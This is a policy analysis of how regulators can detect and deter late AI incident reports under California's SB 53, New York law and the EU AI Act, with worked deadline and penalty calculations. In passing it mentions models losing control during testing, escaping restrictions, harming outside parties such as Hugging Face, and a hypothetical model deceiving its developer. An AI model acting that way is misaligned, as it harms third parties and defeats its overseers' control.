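A regulator that suspects a missed deadline can demand the company's records. The Commission can do so through a request for information, and a state attorney general through a subpoena. These powers are the most reliable way to establish when a company learned what it had to report, because chat messages, incident tickets and calendar invitations carry timestamps that the people who write them rarely think about.

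The process takes months. The Commission sent its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 and was still assessing the replies in early December. A company can also answer narrowly, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. If a company runs its incident reviews through its legal department, attorney–client privilege may protect some of the messages. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, but an investigator may have to reconstruct them from other sources, such as the alert that prompted the review.

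In California, some of the records may no longer exist, because SB 53 sets no retention period for the logs and messages behind an incident report. The law's only express retention rule applies to passages that a developer redacts from its published documents, which the developer must keep for five years.

### Published model reports

A regulator could learn of a missed deadline at almost no cost by reading the public documents that developers release with a model. These might describe an incident during testing that the company never reported, or give the month in which a model first showed a dangerous ability. California also requires large developers to summarise how much outside evaluators took part, so an investigator can learn whom else to ask.

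But the company chooses what to write, and its public account may differ from its private one, so a published document is weak evidence of what the company believed on a particular date. In August 2026 Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that a higher figure than two was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. Neither version was false, and no deadline depended on the difference.

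These reports also arrive late. If a model deceived its developer in February and reached the market in September, California's 15-day deadline would have passed months before the release.

### Comparing reports to different authorities

From January 2027, a large developer may have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the AI Office. Each report shows that the company knew about the incident by the date it filed the report. If DFS receives a report on 4 June and Cal OES receives one about the same incident on 30 June, California can use the first report to show that the second was late, without searching the company's messages. The company had discovered the incident by 4 June at the latest, so its California report was due by 19 June and came at least 11 days late.

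An authority cannot easily see what a company has reported to another authority, because each keeps its reports confidential. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That last phrase might cover an agency in New York, but it does not obviously cover the European Commission. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement. An authority could more simply ask the company for copies of whatever it has filed elsewhere.

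A report in one jurisdiction does not prove that the company missed a deadline in another, because the laws cover different events. Comparing reports also can't reveal a missed deadline if the company has told nobody about the event.

### Computing records

For the EU's threshold notices, the relevant fact is a number that a company can calculate. The operations used in training are roughly:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

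Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. It performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 per day, and passes the EU threshold of 10^25 operations on the 29th day. The training logs should show when this happened to within hours. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's invoices are a second record that the developer can't easily alter. The Commission would normally have to get those invoices from the developer, because its power to request information applies to the developer of the model.

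Outsiders may know a model's size or the capacity of a data centre, but they can only estimate its training compute. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two can't show whether a model at 1.3 × 10^25 operations has crossed a threshold of 10^25. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers under California's threshold of 10^26 operations, presumably because others had not disclosed enough to be sure.

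Operations used in later fine-tuning and other training also count toward California's threshold. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run and another 1.5 × 10^25 in later training would cross the threshold, possibly months after the original run ended. An investigator who looked only at that run would conclude that the law did not apply.

Computing records show when a model crossed the computing threshold. That is enough to tell whether a threshold notice was late, because the two-week deadline can run from that date. The records do not help with incidents, except perhaps to show that a particular model was running at the time.

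### A worked example

Suppose a provider's model passes 10^25 operations on day 0. An engineer notices on day 3 and messages a manager. The Commission receives the notice on day 40. If the deadline runs from day 0, the notice was due by day 14 and arrived 26 days late.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | The provider | The model crossed the threshold on day 0 |
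| Invoices for computing time | The provider and its cloud company | Roughly when the model crossed, as a check on the log |
| The engineer's message | The provider | Staff knew on day 3 |
| Estimate made before training | The provider | Whether the provider expected the crossing, which could make the deadline earlier |
| Acknowledgement of the notice | The Commission and the provider | The notice arrived on day 40 |

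The training log and the acknowledgement together prove the delay. The engineer's message suggests that the provider knew about the crossing for 37 days before reporting it. Without the message, the Commission could still argue that a provider that failed to read its own training log was negligent.

The message matters far more if the event on day 0 was an incident, because the deadlines then depend on when the company found out. The table assumes that the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach that the company had to report to all three authorities. The last column shows what happens if the company claims to have discovered the breach on day 38 and nobody can prove otherwise.

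| Deadline | Due date if discovered on day 3 | Lateness of a report on day 40 | Due date if discovered on day 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | Day 6 | 34 days | Day 41 |
| EU Code of Practice, five days | Day 8 | 32 days | Day 43 |
| California, 15 days | Day 18 | 22 days | Day 53 |

With the message, the report is at least three weeks late everywhere. Without it, the company appears to have met all three deadlines.

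### Ways to make lateness easier to prove

The easiest improvement would be for Cal OES and DFS to ask on the reporting form when an alert first fired, when a person first looked at it and when the company decided that it was reportable. A company could lie, but it would have to commit to dates that an employee or subpoenaed records might later contradict.

A duty to keep a dated incident log would go further, because the log would include events that the company decided not to report. Staff might rewrite the log after a scandal, so the company could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of it each week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone edits the file, but it reveals nothing about the contents. Calculating it takes negligible computing power. A larger drawback is that people write less candidly when they expect a prosecutor to read the log, and engineers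 who avoid writing things down may also investigate incidents less well. The log would also miss any incident that nobody entered.

The retention period should be at least as long as the period in which a regulator can act. The Code of Practice's five-year retention rule matches the Commission's basic limitation period. A similar rule in California would mainly require companies to keep material that most of them probably keep already.

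Regulators could also require a nil return, a signed statement that nothing reportable happened during a period. At present, silence from a developer could mean that it had no incidents, that it missed one or that it is hiding one. An executive who had to sign a nil return would have reason to ask the security team about incidents first. Large developers in California already send a summary of internal risks every three months, and New York will require one from January 2027, so developers could attach the nil return to that summary. False nil returns would need their own penalty, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework.

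A nil return is only as informative as the definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still has no settled definition of what companies must report. If Cal OES is right that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold, the attack would not have prevented OpenAI from honestly signing a nil return for that quarter. A better version would require the company to list the incidents it considered and rejected, with a one-sentence explanation for each. OpenAI has counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, so the list could be long, but an official could read it in an afternoon.

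Audits would test whether logs and nil returns are true. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required an annual independent audit and given the Attorney General access to the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex's summary. The state has since passed two weaker laws, neither of which requires a developer to undergo an audit. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

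That may change. In November 2026, Newsom's office recommended mandatory independent oversight and wider incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Assure Act, part of a package of bills that lawmakers introduced on 7 December, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

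Audits are the most expensive of these remedies. Auditors need to understand frontier models, and many of the people who understand them work for the companies or have friends there. Auditors also need access to secrets that competitors and hostile governments would like to steal. An annual audit could also come too late. If a developer missed a deadline in February 2028 and the auditor found it in March 2029, California's usual one-year period for seeking a statutory penalty might have expired. Auditors who work in the company all year would avoid that problem if the law required them to report a missed deadline to the state when they found it.

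## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter delay

California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is probably large enough to make a big developer keep track of its filing deadlines but too small to stop it from hiding a serious incident. OpenAI took in that much every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum fine would deter most delays if companies expected the Commission to impose it, but past fines for late reports give them little reason to expect that. Fixed penalties can also discourage late reporting, because a company that has missed its deadline may find it cheaper to stay silent.

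### When delay pays

The usual model for this question comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it also fits a late report to a regulator.

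Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, sets out Becker's formula for the expected benefit of an offence:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the money gained, f is the fine, p is the probability of detection and conviction, and U converts money into satisfaction ("utility"). A company that cares only about its average profit can leave out U, and the formula becomes Y − p × f. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction gives an expected punishment of $100.

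A late report can also cost a company money in ways that have nothing to do with the penalty, so the condition needs one more term. Delay pays when:

G > p × F + L

- G is the gain from delay, such as time to close a funding round or launch a model before an authority starts asking questions.
- p is the probability that the company ends up paying a penalty. The authority has to discover the delay, decide to act and win. If the chances of those steps are 50, 50 and 80 percent, p is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or one in five.
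- F is the penalty the company would actually pay, which may be far below the legal maximum.
- L is whatever else the company expects to lose because it delayed, such as customers or a lawsuit. Losses that the incident would have caused anyway do not count.

The expected penalty is p × F, the chance of a penalty times its size. For a company that cares only about this average, doubling the chance deters as much as doubling the size. In practice the chance may matter more. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe this, though he says none of the prominent theories of his time explained why.

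The model describes a deliberate choice to report late, but many late reports, such as Twitter's, result from mistakes. Penalties can reduce these mistakes only indirectly, by giving companies a reason to spend more on compliance.

### A developer with $20 billion in revenue

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $38,000 a minute. It earns California's $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's 3 percent comes to $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. If delaying a report is worth $10 million to the company, the chance of a penalty is one in five and there are no other losses, the penalty has to exceed:

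$10 million ÷ 0.2 = $50 million

That is 50 times California's cap for one violation and a twelfth of the EU maximum. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, and nobody can measure any of them well.

| Gain from delay | Chance of a penalty | Other expected losses | Penalty needed | Multiple of California's cap | Share of the EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 5 | None | $50 million | 50 | 8 percent |
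| $10 million | 1 in 20 | None | $200 million | 200 | 33 percent |
| $10 million | 1 in 5 | $8 million | $10 million | 10 | 2 percent |
| $100,000 | 1 in 5 | None | $500,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 percent |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 | None | $1 billion | 1,000 | 167 percent |

The $100,000 row describes a company that delays a report because it would rather not pull engineers off a launch to write it. California's cap is enough to deter that kind of delay, but it is far too low to deter a company that would gain millions by hiding something, unless the other losses provide nearly all of the deterrence.

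The EU maximum is large enough in every row except the last, but the calculation should use the fine a company expects. The Irish regulator fined Twitter 0.7 percent of the maximum under the EU's data protection law. The same share of a $600 million maximum is about $4.3 million, and a one-in-five chance of paying it gives an expected penalty of less than $1 million. To impose a $50 million fine, the Commission would have to use a percentage of its maximum more than eleven times as high as the Irish regulator's.

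Hiding many incidents is riskier than hiding one. Stigler points out that if each offence has a chance p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a developer hides 80 reportable incidents, each with a 2 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^80, or about 80 percent. Stigler adds that p rises after the first detection because the authority learns the offender's habits. Something similar happened to OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, it acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators, although it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody has shown that the law required OpenAI to report any of them.

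### The same sums for OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading developers are already much bigger than the company in the example. OpenAI told investors that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $16.956 billion, based on the company's filing for its planned stock market listing.

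| | Example company | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the latest pace | $20 billion a year | $40 billion a year | $68 billion a year |
| Time to earn $1 million (California, or New York for a first violation) | 26 minutes | 13 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Time to earn $3 million (New York, subsequent violation) | 79 minutes | 40 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 3 percent of a year's revenue at that pace (EU) | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |

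Revenue gives a sense of scale, but a company pays penalties out of profit or savings. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, but it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even a $2 billion fine would therefore not threaten its survival.

The timing of an EU fine matters more when a company is growing fast, because the cap probably depends on turnover in the year before the Commission's decision. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue that year was $1,382 million, which is $5.5 billion at an annual rate and would put the cap at about $166 million. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about $50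 billion and the cap about $1.5 billion. A fine decided in January 2027 could therefore be about nine times as large as one decided a month earlier.

The gain from delay is harder to estimate than the cap. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A drop of a thousandth of 1 percent on bad news would cost the company's owners $12.5 million, so the $10 million in the example may be low for a serious incident at a bad moment. But California keeps incident reports confidential, so investors would not learn of an incident from a prompt report to Cal OES. By delaying, the company mainly avoids the attention of the authorities. If the incident is about to become public anyway, the gain may be close to zero.

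### Why silence can cost less than a late report

Stigler explains why punishment should grow with the offence. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra deterrence against committing a worse offence "marginal deterrence". California's penalty cap provides very little marginal deterrence because it does not grow with the delay.

A developer that has missed the deadline has an incentive to stay silent, because a late report gives the authority the evidence it needs to impose a penalty. Suppose a developer is 30 days late and would certainly pay $1 million if it reported now. If it stays silent and has a one-in-five chance of the same penalty, it expects to pay $200,000. A court could weaken this incentive by treating a late but voluntary report as a less severe violation, but the statute does not guarantee that.

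A penalty that grows by the day restores some of the incentive to report late rather than stay silent. At $50,000 a day, a developer that reported 30 days late would pay $1.5 million. If it stayed silent and the authority found out after two years, it would owe $36.5 million. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be $7.3 million, so reporting would be much cheaper. New York already charges by the day, but only for registration failures.

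Daily penalties discourage a company from reporting once it has waited too long. In the same example, a developer that came forward after 146 days of silence would owe $7.3 million, the same amount it expects to pay if it never does. Each day after that makes coming forward less attractive, so the authority needs some way to make late reporting worthwhile.

A discount for self-reporting would give companies that miss a notification deadline a reason to come forward. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) add self-reporting to the standard model of enforcement and find two advantages. The authority saves money because it does not have to detect people who report themselves, and those people bear less risk because they face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. If a company that stays silent has a one-in-five chance of paying a $1 million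 penalty, its expected penalty is $200,000. A company that comes forward should pay slightly less than that, which requires a discount of more than 80 percent.

The discount mostly changes what the authority learns. Despite its size, it barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to miss the deadline still faces an expected cost of about $200,000, whatever it does later.

Kaplow and Shavell considered a different situation, in which the harmful act being reported is itself punishable. SB 53 penalizes failing to report an incident but not the incident itself. But a report can still lead an attorney general to sue under another law, and Cal OES can't promise that it won't. Even a complete waiver of the late-reporting penalty might not persuade a company to report if it mainly fears such a lawsuit.

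### The reward for not looking

California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never discovers one can't miss it. Suppose monitoring its models would cost a company $2 million a year, with a one-in-four chance of finding a reportable incident. Reporting an incident promptly would cost another $10 million in investigations and repairs, while hiding one would carry a one-in-five chance of a penalty.

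| Choice | Expected yearly cost with a $1 million penalty | Expected yearly cost with a $100 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and report on time | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Monitor and hide what turns up | $2.05 million | $7 million |
| Do not monitor | Nothing | Nothing |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold makes hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it, as intended, but it doesn't affect a company that chose not to look for incidents. In a related argument about corporate crime, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen wrote in 1994 that heavier liability can lead a company to investigate its employees less, because investigating them makes the government more likely to convict the company.

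The table leaves out good reasons to monitor. A model that escapes its restrictions can damage the developer's own systems, and an undetected incident can grow until it becomes widely known. Developers that monitor poorly can also face legal action under general law, as in California's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of failing to monitor its experiments adequately. Still, these pressures are less definite than a deadline with a financial penalty.

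Legislators can deal with this by counting the deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have known, as American product safety law in effect does, or by penalising inadequate monitoring directly, as OpenAI's August proposal for a duty to monitor would allow. The second approach is easier to enforce before anything goes wrong, since an inspector can check whether monitoring exists but would struggle to reconstruct what that monitoring might have found.

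### "Modest" state penalties

Berman and Oberfield call New York's penalties "modest", and most of the legislators who had voted for caps ten times higher presumably agreed. Governor Newsom said that California's law as a whole, SB 53, "does a little, not enough", in a remark quoted by ARI.

The sums above support this view for a single incident that a company badly wants to hide. Even the original New York cap of $10 million would be less than the $50 million in the example. Counting each day of delay as a separate violation could change the result in California, but a company can reasonably expect to win a dispute over that count.

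Research on other industries suggests that deterrence depends on more than the size of the penalty. In 2005 the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills started to take the regulator more seriously. A first $1 million penalty under SB 53 might likewise deter more delay than its size would suggest.

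However, the comparison makes the AI laws look more effective than they are. Paper mills had to send regulators regular measurements of their discharges, which usually revealed violations. Regulators get no such data from an AI developer that hides an incident. ARI's main complaint about SB 53 is the lack of verification, not the size of the penalty. In Becker's terms, verification is the better target, because even a $100 million penalty has an expected value of only $2 million if the chance of incurring it is one in fifty.

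### Lawsuits, reputation and investors

A company may care less about the statutory penalty than about the other consequences of enforcement. Christoph makes a similar argument about the EU's Digital Services Act. He writes that platforms that might have treated the law as a formality "recalibrated" once the Commission began asking questions and opening proceedings, even before any fines. If he is right, the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may already be changing how developers report.

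The best evidence for this view comes from the stock market. In 2008 the economists Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through all legal penalties. A 2018 study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne found that companies that had disclosed a cyberattack lost about 0.7 percent of their market value, while those that had withheld one lost about 3.6 percent in the month it came to light. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation that Anthropic is seeking, the difference would be about $40 billion. That figure probably overstates the loss from hiding an attack, because companies hide their worst ones.

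Other research suggests that reputational losses may be a weaker deterrent for AI incidents. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found in 2017 that British financial firms lost nearly nine times as much through reputation as through fines when they had wronged customers or investors, but found no such loss when the misconduct hurt outsiders. Hugging Face, the German wiki and RubyGems were all outsiders. Announcing its lawsuit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objected that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Customers seldom punish a company for this kind of harm.

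OpenAI's revenue fits that pattern. It rose by nearly 50 percent in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack. New models and price cuts explain much of the growth, according to The Straits Times, and revenue might have risen faster without the scandal. Growth later stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue did not grow over two months and that results were nearly 20 percent below the company's projections. Competition seems a likelier cause than disapproval, though the figures aren't enough to tell.

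Investor disclosure is more promising, because a company that misleads investors risks lawsuits from people who can show what they lost. For example, Rijo reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in a filing on 2 November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated research. Eight days later it told them it had met the threshold. No AI law required either statement by that date.

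This pressure is weaker on some developers than on others. OpenAI has postponed any listing until 2027, so it does not yet have to make the regular public disclosures required of a listed company. Anthropic's shareholders will be able to sell their shares but not take control of the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will choose most of the directors. Securities law also covers what matters to investors, so an incident that endangered a hospital but barely affected profits might fall outside it.

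Candour can also harm a developer. The same filing warns that Anthropic's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A developer that expects such a reaction may prefer to report only what it must.

Losing access to the EU market could cost far more than the other penalties. If Europe provided a fifth of the example company's revenue, a 30-day suspension would cost it about $330 million in sales. But the Commission is unlikely to withdraw a model over a late report alone. If the chance of a suspension were 1 percent, the expected loss would be $3.3 million, a third of what the company gains by delaying.

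Together, these pressures could easily outweigh a state penalty. But they are strongest after a scandal, when the authorities already know about the incident. They give developers the least reason to report incidents that would never reach the press, which are the ones where a reporting duty matters most.

### The risks of heavier penalties

Trade associations already objected that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and a larger penalty would strengthen that objection. Anthropic has taken a middle position in its proposals for transparency rules. It wants "flexible, lightweight requirements", but would make it illegal for developers to lie about complying with their own safety frameworks.

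Large penalties could lead companies to protect themselves by reporting everything. The economist Előd Takáts developed this argument about banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. If the fine for missing a money launderer is very high and a needless report costs nothing, banks report transactions that hardly look suspicious, and the authorities can no longer pick out the important ones. He found evidence from the United States consistent with this.

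Defensive reporting is probably a smaller problem for frontier AI than for banking. Banks handle millions of transactions, whereas few companies train frontier models. If ten developers each reported 80 incidents a year, Cal OES would receive about 15 reports a week. Staff could read them, though they might struggle to investigate them. Unclear definitions also cause much defensive reporting, and a legislature can clarify those without lowering the penalty.

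The worry about monitoring deserves more weight, for the reasons Arlen gave. If a law raised the penalty for late reports to $100 million and changed nothing else, companies might file fewer late reports but also discover fewer reportable events. Stigler also cautions that punishing the innocent is costly and weakens deterrence. If a careful company can still be fined for an honest judgement that an event did not qualify, companies have less reason to be careful.

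These arguments support changing the structure of the penalties as well as their size, but they are not evidence that $1 million is the right figure. A penalty equal to eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue seems unlikely to strike the right balance.

### Ways to change the penalties

A better penalty should make hiding an incident cost more than the delay is worth, and make a late report cost less than continued silence. The table compares several rules for the $20 billion developer with $10 million to gain. It assumes that the authority always penalises a late report and that one in five hidden incidents comes to light, after two years.

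| Rule | Expected cost of hiding | Cost of reporting 30 days late |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty of $1 million | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Turnover-based fine of $60 million, a tenth of the EU maximum | $12 million | $60 million |
| $100,000 for each day of delay | $14.6 million | $3 million |
| The $60 million fine, with 90 percent off for an unprompted late report | $12 million | $6 million |

A cap on fines based on turnover keeps pace with companies that double in size within months. On its own, though, it gives a company that has missed a deadline more reason to stay silent, because reporting late exposes it to a much larger fine. It also does little to deter a well-funded start-up with hardly any sales, unless the law sets a minimum level for the cap, as the AI Act does at €15 million.

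A daily penalty gives the company a reason to hurry and requires no argument about how severe a delay was. But the authority has to know the day the reporting period began, which is often the hardest fact to prove. The law would also need to cap the total, or a company that forgot to file a form for three years could owe over $100 million even if the omission did no harm.

Leniency is easy to introduce, since an attorney general can publish a policy without waiting for the legislature. If the discount were always available, though, a company could hide an incident and confess only when a journalist called. The discount should therefore shrink as the delay grows, and end once the authority or the press has started asking about the incident. The Commission could offer a similar discount through its duty to weigh the gravity and duration of an infringement. Announcing it in advance would help,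 because companies can't respond to leniency they don't know about.

Executive certification makes a person liable for what a company reports. Without it, shareholders pay the company's penalties, while the manager who decides to keep quiet may lose nothing. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the heads of listed American companies to certify their financial reports, and knowingly certifying a false one can bring up to ten years in prison. A similar requirement for AI incident reports would make concealment much riskier for the executive who signs. It could also encourage staff to keep bad news from that executive, who should therefore have to certify both that the company searched for incidents and what it found.

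Employees who helped to conceal an incident also need leniency if they report it themselves. Angelucci and Han explain that corporate self-reporting schemes reduce the company's penalty and often shield the employees involved, but schemes for employees who come forward on their own are rare. An engineer who helped to hide an incident may want to report it months later, when the company still has not. If reporting would expose the engineer to punishment, they may stay silent, and the authority would lose its best witness.

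Combining these measures is more promising than choosing one. A 2014 review of research on corporate crime, led by the criminologist Sally Simpson, found little consistent evidence that punishment alone deters companies, but better results where regulators used several methods together. For California, a reasonable package would be a maximum penalty based on turnover, a daily penalty up to that maximum, a large discount for companies that come forward unprompted, and a separate penalty for failing to monitor. The Attorney General could offer the discount now, but the other three would need new legislation.
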